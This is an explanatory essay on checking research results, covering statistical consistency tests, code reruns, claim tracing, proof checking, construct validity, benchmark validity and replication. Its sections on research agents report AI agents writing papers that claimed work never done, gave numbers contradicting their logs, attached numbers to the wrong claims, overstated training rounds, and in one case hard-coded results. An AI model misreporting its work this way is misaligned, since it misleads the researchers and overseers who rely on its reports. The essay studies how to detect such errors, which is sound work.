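# Mechanical checking and evaluative judgment in scrutinizing research results

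## What there is to scrutinize in a research result

A research result is a claim about the world together with the evidence for it. Other people scrutinize it to decide whether to believe the claim, build on it or act on it. Scrutiny takes two forms. In mechanical checking, people follow a fixed procedure to verify that the data, code and statistics match what the paper says. In evaluative judgment, they ask whether the result measures what its authors say it does, whether it holds elsewhere, whether it answers the right question and whether it matters.

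Readers judge research results much more than they check them. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, begin with the doubts a skeptical reader usually has: whether the design justifies the conclusion, whether the measures are valid, whether another analysis would give the same answer, and whether the finding generalizes. They add that even this reader ordinarily assumes a study's authors reported their numbers correctly.

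### The parts of a result

In a hypothetical example, a team claims that a training method makes a language model (an AI system that produces text) more truthful. On the same 500 questions, the model stated a falsehood 120 times before training (24%) and 60 times after (12%).

The team's question was whether the method makes the model more truthful. The construct, meaning the property the study is about, is truthfulness. Nobody can observe truthfulness directly, so the team used a measure, the number of times the model stated a falsehood. The data are the questions and the model's answers to them. The code is the software the team used to train the model, ask it the questions and count the falsehoods. The statistic is the two percentages and the difference between them. The written claim is the sentence that readers will remember and repeat.

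Problems can arise at any of these points. Two competent people can understand the same question differently, and careful work afterwards will not reconcile their answers. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) had hundreds of analysts rework the data of published studies, and they list an ambiguous research question among the major reasons such analysts reach different results. Another is that most concepts can be operationalized, or turned into something a researcher can count, in several ways.

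A paper's numbers can be correct even when it is wrong about the construct being studied. Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022), in *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, imagine a study which finds that increasing people's empathy reduces racial bias. If the exercise meant to raise empathy also changed something else about the participants, the paper may report the drop in bias correctly but explain it wrongly. Methodologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which the recorded quantity supports conclusions about the construct.

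A measure can be precise but inaccurate. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) illustrates this with an archery target on which three arrows sit close together in the outer ring. An onlooker can tell that the shots are off only because the bull's eye is visible. When nobody knows the true value, a tight cluster of measurements may just reflect a bias they all share.

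Failures in data and code are more mundane. Records get muddled, files disappear when a researcher changes jobs, and programs drop cases they should have kept. Small slips in code can produce serious errors in the reported results. For this reason, Jon Claerbout, who worked with recordings of seismic waves, started a movement in the early 1990s to have researchers publish their data and code with their papers. Datasets can also differ without anyone having made a mistake, because analysts must decide which observations to exclude and how to prepare the rest, and more than one choice may be defensible.

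The same holds for the statistic. An analyst chooses a model, which other variables to adjust for, and a rule for drawing a conclusion. A common rule is statistical significance. The analyst computes how often data at least as extreme as those observed would turn up if there were no effect, and treats the finding as positive if that probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. The National Academies committee blamed inappropriate reliance on this threshold for biases in what researchers report and journals publish.

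Finally, authors can make mistakes when they write up the result. They can mistype numbers, describe a different statistical model from the one they ran, or give a sample size that differs from the one in the file. They may also claim more than they found. In the constructed example, the written claim covers language models in general, but the team tested only one.

How easily a fault can be found depends partly on where in the study it arises. Researchers call the data, code, logs, tables and written claims that a study leaves for inspection its artifacts. Comparing artifacts can expose a mistyped percentage, because the paper and the data file disagree. It is much less likely to expose a poorly chosen measure, which may not create any disagreement, since the code can run without error on complete data and print a correct number about the wrong thing.

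### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Researchers have long tested results by repeating some or all of the work, but they have never agreed on what to call it. In some fields, "reproducing" a result means rerunning the original authors' code on their data, and "replicating" it means collecting new data. Other fields reverse the two meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer science, adopted the reversed meanings in 2016 for the badges it attaches to articles.

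The National Academies committee defined three terms for use in all fields. Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results using the same input data, computational steps, methods, code, and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that aim at the same scientific question, each with its own data. Generalizability means that results also hold in contexts or populations different from the original one.

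Robustness fits between reproducibility and replicability. Nosek and colleagues define a robustness test as one that keeps the data and changes the analysis strategy. In the truthfulness example, a reproducibility test would repeat the team's own count on the recorded answers and should give 120 and 60. A robustness test would count the same answers in another reasonable way. For a replicability test, a second team would collect new answers to settle the same research question.

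In April 2026, *Nature* published three large studies of social and behavioral research from 2009 to 2018, each measuring one of these properties. They give a sense of how much the three tests differ in practice.

To test reproducibility, Miske and colleagues sampled 600 papers and found that only 24.0% had data available. They could assess 143 papers, after rebuilding some of the datasets from the original sources. Of these, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effects or within 0.05 of the original p-values. Miske and colleagues precisely reproduced about three quarters of the papers whose authors had supplied both data and code, but only about one in nine of those for which they had to rebuild the dataset.

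Nosek and colleagues distinguish an outcome failure, in which the reanalysis gives a different number, from a process failure, in which nobody can repeat the analysis because data, code or software are missing. An outcome failure suggests that the original number may be wrong, or that the person repeating the work made a mistake. A process failure leaves the number unverified, as it is for most of the 600 papers.

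Aczel and colleagues tested robustness on 100 studies. They took one claim from each, gave the claim and the original data to at least five analysts working independently, and asked them to use their best judgment. The level of agreement with the original studies depends on how agreement is defined. When effects were expressed in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them, only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. These disagreements arose even though the team had already excluded studies whose published results it failed to reproduce during screening. Some may come from mistakes by the analysts, but analysts who rated their own expertise higher did not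 get results closer to the originals.

Replication was even harder to score. *Nature*'s third study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers against new evidence. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The researchers also applied twelve other criteria from the literature, and the success rate across all thirteen ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from a method that pools the new evidence with the old, so the original finding counts toward its own replication. The median correlation also fell, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decrease was to be expected because the researchers had selected only positive findings.

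Before anyone can apply such a criterion, somebody must decide what counts as doing the study again. Suppose a 2009 study of political behavior in the United States showed its participants President Obama. A team repeating it today could show Obama again, or the current U.S. president, or the leader of whatever country the participants live in. The right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus the original claim was about, and the files do not show that. The authors, like Nosek and colleagues, call this decision a theoretical commitment. The National Academies had also warned that the result of assessing replicability may be a matter of degree instead of a pass or a fail, whereas reproducing a computation can often be expected to give nearly identical output, down to the last bit.

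The percentages describe one group of disciplines in one decade, so we can't assume they hold for machine learning or physics. Nosek and colleagues also point out that a finding can be reproducible, robust and replicable but still invalid, for example because every replication uses the same bad measure. This is a point of logic, so it applies to those fields too.

### What peer review asks

Most published research also goes through peer review, in which a journal or conference uses criticism from other researchers in the field to decide whether to accept a manuscript. The medical publisher BMJ's *How to peer review* gives the purpose as assessing the validity, quality and originality of articles. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, requires its reviewers to assess quality (whether the work is technically sound and the evidence supports the claims), clarity, significance (including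 whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them) and originality. Reviewers do not normally repeat the work, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line of a proof, even when it is the paper's main contribution.

Journals can limit what reviewers assess. The publisher PLOS tells reviewers for *PLOS One* and four sister journals to evaluate scientific validity and ethical and technical rigor, but not the perceived importance or novelty of the findings. These reviewers still need plenty of judgment, because deciding whether data support a conclusion takes more than comparing two files.

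### Why the division of labor matters now

These arrangements all developed when producing a result was slow. Research agents, AI systems that plan, code, run and write up studies with little human help, have begun to change that. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of commercially available agents literature, computing tools and a scope, such as a topic in optimization theory, but no scientific ideas. They told the agents to make progress and not stop. The subscriptions cost 800 dollars a month. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts, as well as proposals for laboratory experiments. The output totaled 1,699 pages. After its first day, one run had already produced more notes than the two researchers could read in a week.

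They estimate that a full review would take them months. The quality of the output is as uncertain as that estimate. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but this is weak evidence about the rest. The fields were also mostly theoretical ones, where an agent needs no laboratory. But the mismatch in speed does not depend on every draft being good, because bad drafts also take time to reject.

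The system under this pressure already has little spare capacity. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize, human reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which 46% of the respondents whose work AI had sped up spent over a quarter of the saved time on checking its output. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) raises the broader concern that agents increase output while the capacity to verify it stays constant.

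In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Ryan Cory-Wright, who works on optimization and machine learning at Imperial College London, recommends automated checks wherever possible and human oversight where scientific judgment matters. This division of labor rests on two claims that could each be false.

Automation may reach mechanical checking before evaluative judgment. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) offers some support, reporting that agents save the most effort where researchers can specify the expected behavior in advance and test for it automatically. That finding covers research tasks in general, however, and scrutinizing somebody else's result may not follow the same pattern. Missing data and code can stop an otherwise trivial check, as the reproducibility figures show. Meanwhile, an AI system can write a fluent, though not necessarily sound, opinion on a paper's importance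 without opening any files.

The other claim is that evaluative judgment will stay with people. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* argues that if scientists cannot trust AI-generated science without verification, they cannot trust AI-generated verification without verifying that too, so the chain has to end in human judgment. But people also make mistakes in judgment, and science has always had to decide how far to trust them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt whole research projects, leaves the question open, asking what such agents can do without human judgment and how a reviewer would know.

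## Mechanical checking: what it is and what it can establish

A test of a result is a mechanical check if it meets three conditions. The checker, whether a person or a program, fixes the procedure in advance, including what counts as a pass. The outcome depends only on the artifacts. And competent checkers who follow the procedure get the same answer.

Suppose that in the truthfulness example the trained model had stated 61 falsehoods instead of 60. That is 12.2% of 500 answers, and the paper reports 12%. The paper passes if percentages must be correct to the nearest whole number, but fails if they must be correct to one decimal place. Either rule is acceptable, but a checker who chooses between them after seeing the numbers can pass or fail the paper at will.

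The team's data file marks each answer as true or false. Anyone can count the marks using only the file, then compare the total with the one in the paper. To determine whether the answers marked false really were false, a checker has to know something about the subject of each question, which the file doesn't provide.

Agreement between checkers can be measured. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for extracting the correct answers to financial questions from company filings, to grade AI agents on those questions. A programmer who implemented the rules independently got the same value in 443 of 444 sampled cases. But by the team's own count, 194 of the 216 rules were design choices, and other reasonable choices would have changed some of the answers.

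Writing the criteria down in advance does not guarantee that graders will agree. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, using an idea from one of each paper's authors. An AI grader assessed the integrity of all 135 submissions against preset criteria, such as whether the code matched the method described. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of them using the same criteria and instructions but a different AI model and setup. The original grader had passed six of the 30, and the new one passed twelve. Nobody has worked out which grader was right, so the criteria may have been loose or one of the graders may have applied them badly. Until someone does, these grades can't be treated as the outcome of a mechanical check.

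Agreement is mainly a sign that the procedure is complete and that the artifacts settle the outcome. It is not enough by itself, because ten reviewers can agree that a paper is unimportant without having followed any procedure.

### Comparing a paper's numbers with each other

The easiest checks require only the paper. Authors who report a statistical test usually give three linked numbers: a test statistic, which grows as the data depart from what one would expect if there were no effect; the degrees of freedom, which depend largely on the sample size; and the p-value, which can be calculated from the other two. If a paper reports t(28) = 2.20, p = .01, a reader can calculate that the p-value should be about .036, or about .018 if the authors were testing for an effect in one direction only. Neither matches the reported .01, so the paper contains an error.

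A program called statcheck automates this calculation. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe its four steps in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. The program converts an article to plain text, searches for results written in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the reported one. It labels a mismatch an inconsistency, or a gross inconsistency if the two values fall on opposite sides of the .05 threshold for statistical significance.

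The comparison has to allow for rounding. A reported result of t(28) = 2.0, p < .05 passes, even though the p-value recalculated from t = 2.0 is .055. The t may have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, which corresponds to p-values between .0498 and .0613, and part of that range lies below .05.

Nuijten's team ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% at least one gross inconsistency. Among individual results, only 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% grossly inconsistent. The rates for articles were much higher because the median article had eleven results, any of which could contain a mistake. Psychology is not unusual in this. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* used the same program and found inconsistencies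 in 67 of 173 articles.

Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as statistically significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). This may be because researchers round p-values down on purpose, because they fail to double-check numbers they were hoping for, or because they make mistakes equally in both directions and journals prefer the ones that look positive. It is impossible to tell from the recalculated p-values which explanation is right.

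Mechanical checks often cannot show which number is wrong. If an author types F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001 when the statistic was really 12.03, statcheck flags a gross inconsistency even though the p-value is correct. Somebody needs the data to determine which number is wrong. The philosophy survey included one article in which all 15 tests of one type were inconsistent, most of them grossly, and the researchers could only guess at the cause. They judged the article to be an outlier and removed it from their totals.

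Statcheck also makes mistakes. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier hand check of 49 articles, it had read only 67.5% of the results, mostly because it cannot handle tables or extra figures between the statistic and the p-value. It flagged 7.2% of the results it read, while the hand checkers had flagged 4.3% of theirs. Most of the difference came from results reported as p = .000, which the hand checkers had accepted but the program counts as errors because a p-value can't be exactly zero. Both rules are mechanical, and they give different error rates for the same literature. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that statcheck catches over 83% of real errors (its sensitivity) and leaves over 96% of correct results unflagged (its specificity).

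In FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers*, Nuijten calls the program "kind of a spellchecker for statistics." A paper can pass its check and still be wrong, just as a correctly spelled sentence can be false.

The GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, requires even less information. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, and dividing that total by 20 gives possible means that are 0.05 apart. Totals of 69 and 70 give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so a paper that reports a mean of 3.47 contains an error. A checker can detect this without seeing any of the individual answers.

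With N people, the possible means are 1/N apart, so the test catches fewer errors as samples grow. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied the test to four papers from a food research laboratory at Cornell University, puts the test's limit at a sample of 100 for means reported to two decimal places. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 two-digit endings can occur, so a mean with randomly mistyped decimals fails the test about 80% of the time. With 90 people, it fails about 10% of the time.

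In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) applied the test to 260 recent psychology articles. They could test 71, of which 36 contained at least one apparently impossible mean and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. The articles whose authors did not share data may be no better, since earlier work cited by Nuijten's team linked failure to share data with more reporting errors. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, attributes most impossible means to carelessness and only rare cases to dishonesty.

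A pass on statcheck or GRIM shows that the reported numbers could all be true together. Fabricated numbers can also be consistent, particularly if the person who fabricated them knew about the test.

### Rerunning the authors' code

To find out whether a number came from the data, a checker has to run the authors' code on the authors' data. The checker installs the same software, obtains the same files, runs the analysis without changing the method, and compares the output with the paper, within a tolerance set beforehand. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this for papers written by AI agents. The system can repair a file path but can't alter an algorithm, because it might then be testing its own work.

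One study examined 188 repositories, or collections of code and results, from a single automated research system, each meant to accompany a report. It excluded 92 that lacked the report, the code or other necessary files. Among the remaining 96, the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33. But a manual comparison showed that in eight of those 33, the code did not match what the report claimed. One report in the collection, for example, said a technique had reduced prediction error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique.

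A successful rerun establishes that this code, applied to these data, produces this number, but not that the code does what the paper describes. In the extreme case, a script that prints the published number instead of calculating it will reproduce that number on every rerun. Shen and colleagues found one repository with hard-coded results of this kind.

Comparing the code with the paper's description is less clear-cut. In this study, AI models proposed possible discrepancies, and three of the researchers verified them and settled disagreements by discussion. Spotting that a file lacks a named function is mechanical, but it is harder to write a rule for deciding whether a change to an algorithm is big enough to make the description wrong.

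A failed rerun also needs interpretation. One report gave a score of 32.24 on a measure of image quality, and the rerun produced 30.66. The scores differed because a file that should have contained a trained model contained a web page instead, so the auditing system could run only the last stage of the work. The system classified the attempt as blocked rather than as a mismatch, which makes the attempt a process failure in Nosek and colleagues' terms.

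### Tracing each number to its source

A rerun can be expensive, and it may not show which of many outputs the authors meant to report. A third kind of check, claim tracing, follows each number in the paper back to the log entry or table that supports it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) explains that the usual tools for recording provenance, or where data came from, track which programs ran on which files. They do not link each sentence in the paper to its evidence, so the checker has to reconstruct the link.

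Lee and colleagues told their agents in advance that every number in a paper had to trace to an entry in its logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity assessment, most often because the paper claimed work that had never been done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined the same papers to see whether the unsupported numbers were fabricated or had come from the wrong place.

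Two members of the team labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and the other 211 were reported results. The experiment the paper described produced 158 of those results. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run, and six were not in the files. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, were real numbers attached to the wrong claim. The figure is 81% after correcting for how the team chose its sample.

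One agent, for example, reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the baseline the method was supposed to improve on. Another reported that its method increased the number of operations in a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. A third reported a standard deviation as if it were an error rate.

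The obvious automated test is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. This test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, because research agents leave behind so many results that a short decimal will match one by accident. In one agent's files, the value 0.1000 occurred 24 times. When the team altered the reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry.

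Their own checker also compares the words around each number. It extracts every decimal, percentage and number in scientific notation from the paper, along with the surrounding text or the table labels. It then searches the machine-written result files for entries that round to the same value. It ignores the paper's drafts and the agent's notes, because an agent writing a number in its notes is not evidence that an experiment produced it. For each match it calculates a score,

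s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|),

where C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words labeling the entry. The numerator counts the words they share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with everything.

The checker repeats the calculation for ten decoys, nearby values that the paper did not report. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38, and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified it. The best match for the 0.1000 was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The human labelers had independently marked that number as coming from the wrong source.

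The team fixed these thresholds before labeling any claims. Human labelers found that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified were traceable, a precision of 92%. However, the checker certified only about 23% of the results, after weighting for the sample. People could trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in the other. Treating every uncertified number as false would therefore be wrong more often than right, so a person needs to check them. An AI model given the same evidence accepted far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

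Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in finance. They asked AI agents how many shares in a video game company an investment group held at the end of 2022. One agent answered 256, a number it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. Across three agents, numbers that matched the source but were given the wrong meaning made up between 67.5% and 81.8% of the claims that failed at least one part of the check.

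Neither study shows that agents in general misattribute more often than they invent. Each used one set of tasks, and team members labeled the claims in the research study, although the two labelers agreed on 94% of the 48 claims they both examined. The research study also left out whole numbers, which some of the false statements found by the original grader involved, such as a paper's claim of 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. This helps reconcile the two accounts, because an agent can exaggerate how much work it did and also mix up the results of the work it did do.

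Searching for a reported number misses most of the errors, which matters more for checking than how often numbers are invented. A useful check has to establish which run produced the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that even a certified number may come from a flawed experiment.

### Machine-checking a proof

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In a proof assistant such as the program Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks every step against fixed rules of logic and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

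To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author first defines an even number as 2 times some whole number. If the two numbers are 2j and 2k, their sum is 2j + 2k, which equals 2(j + k) and therefore fits the definition. A human reader sees this at once, but the kernel requires the author to justify each step, including the move from 2j + 2k to 2(j + k), from a definition, an axiom or something already proved.

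If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, and the author has not added an unproved assumption, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions. The only remaining doubt about the reasoning is whether the kernel has a bug, and developers keep it small to make that unlikely. Rerunning code cannot give this kind of assurance about an experiment. The kernel's check does not establish whether the formal statement means what the author intended. A rejection shows only that this proof is incomplete or wrong, and the theorem may still be true.

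### Checking the truthfulness result

The truthfulness paper has no formal proof, but a checker can apply the other methods. The counts of 120 and 60 falsehoods, each out of 500 answers, do give the reported 24% and 12%. To test whether the difference is statistically significant, the checker can use an ordinary two-proportion test. Over both rounds the model stated 180 falsehoods in 1,000 answers, a pooled rate of 0.18, so

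z = (0.24 − 0.12) / √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 4.9.

By this test, a difference at least this large would occur less than once in a million times if the training had no effect. (Whether it is the right test for two sets of answers to the same questions is a separate issue.) The checker reruns the counting code on the recorded answers and gets 120 and 60 again. The checker also traces the 12% to the log of the trained model and the 24% to the log of the untrained one, which rules out that the team swapped them or took one from another experiment.

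Every check passes. This establishes that the published figures follow from the recorded answers and the marks the team gave them and that, if the test's assumptions hold, chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. But the paper would still pass if the team had marked many true answers as false, picked 500 questions on which the method happens to work, or counted something that has little to do with truthfulness, because each check compares one artifact with another, and all of them came from the same team.

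## Judging whether a result measures the intended thing and holds elsewhere

In the truthfulness example, the team's paper omits that after training, the model replied to 250 of the 500 questions that it preferred not to answer. Before training, it had answered all 500. The data file has only two marks, true and false, and the team marked these replies as true because they contain no falsehood. So the 60 falsehoods came from 250 real answers, a rate of 24%, the same as before training.

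The mechanical checks missed this because the paper's numbers agree with the file. A checker who reads the recorded replies can find the declined questions and do the sums again, but there is more than one sum to do:

| Quantity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods per question asked | 120/500 = 24% | 60/500 = 12% |
| Falsehoods per question answered | 120/500 = 24% | 60/250 = 24% |
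| True answers per question asked | 380/500 = 76% | 190/500 = 38% |

The first row shows an improvement, the second shows no change, and the third shows a model half as likely to give a true answer. All three calculations are correct. Which one describes the model's truthfulness depends on whether declining to answer counts as truthful, and a reader can't settle that from the file.

### Whether declining counts as truthful

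People who would count a model as more truthful when it declines to answer instead of saying something false can point to how we judge each other. A witness who says she would rather not guess has not lied, and a doctor who won't name a disease before seeing the test results is not being dishonest. On this view, being truthful means not asserting false things. The trained model gives 60 false answers to the 500 questions instead of 120, which is a real gain if the harm comes from falsehoods. The model has become less useful, but usefulness is a different property that the team can measure separately.

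The objection is that a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. The team could have produced its result without any training, by tossing a coin before each question and withholding the model's answer on heads. That would leave an average of 250 answers, 60 of them false, and hardly anyone would say the model had become more truthful. Readers of the paper will also assume that the model's answers are more reliable than before, although about one in four is still false.

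The team could also count how many of the untrained model's 120 falsehoods were on the 250 questions that the trained model declined. If 60 were, the coin is a fair description of what the training did. If 100 were, the model learned to decline questions it used to answer falsely, but it also got worse at the 250 it still answers, where falsehoods rose from 20 to 60. People who disagree about whether declining is truthful could both accept these figures without changing their minds.

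Evidence from outside the study can help more once the team says what the claim is for. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its staff will end up with fewer false beliefs if they use the trained model. That depends on what they do when the model declines to answer. The training helped if they look the answer up in a good reference book, but it may have done harm if they ask a colleague who is less reliable than the model. Somebody could find out what the staff do, but not from the team's files.

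### What construct validity requires

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces formal work on construct validity to psychological testing, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote about it in 1955. Testers wanted to measure things like personality, which nobody can verify directly. They had no true value to compare a score against, so they had to build a case from several kinds of evidence. Samuel Messick later treated construct validity as the overarching concept to which these kinds of evidence contribute.

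The weakest kind is face validity, which is whether the test looks right at first sight. Counting falsehoods, for example, looks like a reasonable way to measure truthfulness. Content validity is whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the property. The declined questions are a problem here, because telling people true things may be an important aspect of truthfulness. Predictive validity is whether scores predict later performance. Convergent validity is whether scores agree with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity is whether they differ from measures of other properties.

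All this evidence supports a particular claim about a score, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of skill at such problems. Its creators also recommended it for probing informal reasoning, but its validity for that purpose is less clear, because solving the problems also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic.

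### How well AI benchmarks measure what they are supposed to

GSM8K is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced or substantially revised language-model benchmarks. A panel of 29 experts answered the same questions about each paper, covering the property the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

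Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the property, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

Some weaknesses come from the way authors collect questions. Over a third of the benchmarks included at least some material because it was easy to get. The reviewers give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers, which are hard for language models. A benchmark can have this fault even if every answer in its key is correct.

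The review mostly records what authors wrote, but a benchmark's validity doesn't depend on whether its paper argues for it. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as bias. They grouped the benchmarks by the property each was supposed to measure, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

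The same reasoning applies to household instruments. Thermometers should all rank the rooms of a house in the same order from coldest to warmest. If one thermometer's ranking is closer to a light meter's than to the other thermometers', it is probably responding to light. Desai and colleagues measured how well benchmarks agreed with a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

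Safety benchmarks for the same property often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks for different properties often agreed as strongly as those for the same property, so scores for "reasoning" and "knowledge" may not measure two separate things. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared property did.

To decide whether a benchmark belonged in another group, the researchers calculated

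D = (average |ρ| with the other group) − (average |ρ| with the rest of its own group).

A positive D means that the benchmark behaves more like the other group. They applied this to BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure social bias, and found that it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. An earlier analysis by different researchers had suggested the same thing. One plausible explanation is that the score counts correct answers, and a model that reasons well gets more questions right whatever its biases. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a commercial model, so a company may be presenting better reasoning as lower bias.

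A low correlation between two benchmarks for the same property may mean that one is bad, or that their authors had different but equally legitimate ideas of the property. When two thermometers give different readings, someone can check them against an instrument already known to be accurate. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated this way. They also had to decide which benchmarks were meant to measure the same property, often from vague descriptions.

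The truthfulness team could use the same method. If its falsehood count ranks models the way refusal benchmarks do, and unlike other truthfulness benchmarks, it is probably measuring reluctance to answer. But the other truthfulness benchmarks also need a rule for handling declined questions. If they all use the team's rule, agreement between the benchmarks would show only that the rule is popular.

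### Whether a result holds elsewhere

Even if everyone agrees on a measure and the trained model does better on it, the team has still tested only one model on 500 questions, while its claim covers language models in general. William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, whose textbook on experiments is a standard reference in the social sciences, treat this as a question of external validity, meaning whether a cause has the same effect with other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. For the truthfulness result, that would mean other models, other questions, other versions of the training method, and conversations with real users instead of a test.

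Researchers can't test every combination of conditions, so they have to decide which differences are likely to matter. A mathematician can reasonably assume that a theorem doesn't depend on the date, but a team that trained a small model has less reason to assume that its method works on one a hundred times larger.

A replication provides some evidence of whether a result holds elsewhere. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* notes that a replication always differs from the original study in its participants, treatments, measurements or settings. If the result appears again despite these differences, it probably does not depend on them. If it does not appear, the original may have been wrong, the replication may have been faulty, or the effect may exist only under some conditions.

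This can leave a dispute open for a long time. The New York Times (2026) describes an ancient hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile, which archaeologists had dated to about 14,500 years ago. Almost 50 years after its discovery, an independent team concluded that people lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers reject the new dates, and settling the dispute will probably require more fieldwork.

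### What the SCORE project found

The three *Nature* studies of reproducibility, robustness and replicability came from one program, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence, or SCORE. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it from 2019, and 865 researchers took part. They drew their material from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioral sciences.

| Test | What the testers changed | Main results |
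|---|---|---|
| Reproduction (143 papers) | Nothing | 53.6% of papers matched precisely, 73.5% at least approximately |
| Robustness (100 papers) | The analysis | 34% of reanalyses gave nearly the same effect, 74% the same conclusion |
| Replication (164 papers) | The data | 49.3% of papers succeeded by the usual criterion |

The rates in this table are not enough to show that many results pass the first test and fail the last, because the teams tested different sets of papers and defined success differently. The papers that failed to replicate might be the same ones that had broken data files.

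Better evidence comes from a SCORE team that compared different measures of repeatability and credibility. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the team found these measures only weakly related, so a result that passes one test may well fail another. The center, a nonprofit that coordinated much of the program, concludes that a broadly applicable shortcut to establishing credibility is unlikely.

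The academic fields also rank differently depending on the measure. Miske and colleagues found higher reproducibility in economics and political science than elsewhere, and education had the lowest rate of data sharing. In the replication study, economics had the lowest success rate (42.5%) and education the highest (63.1%). I would not rank the fields on these results, since the replication study covered only 24 papers in economics and 13 in education, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

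When replications failed, they mostly found no clear effect. Only 9.7% of the papers, after adjusting for papers with several claims, had a statistically significant replication result in the opposite direction. Small samples are a poor explanation for the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. It could still have missed a much smaller effect, and the effects measured in the replications were usually smaller than those in the original papers.

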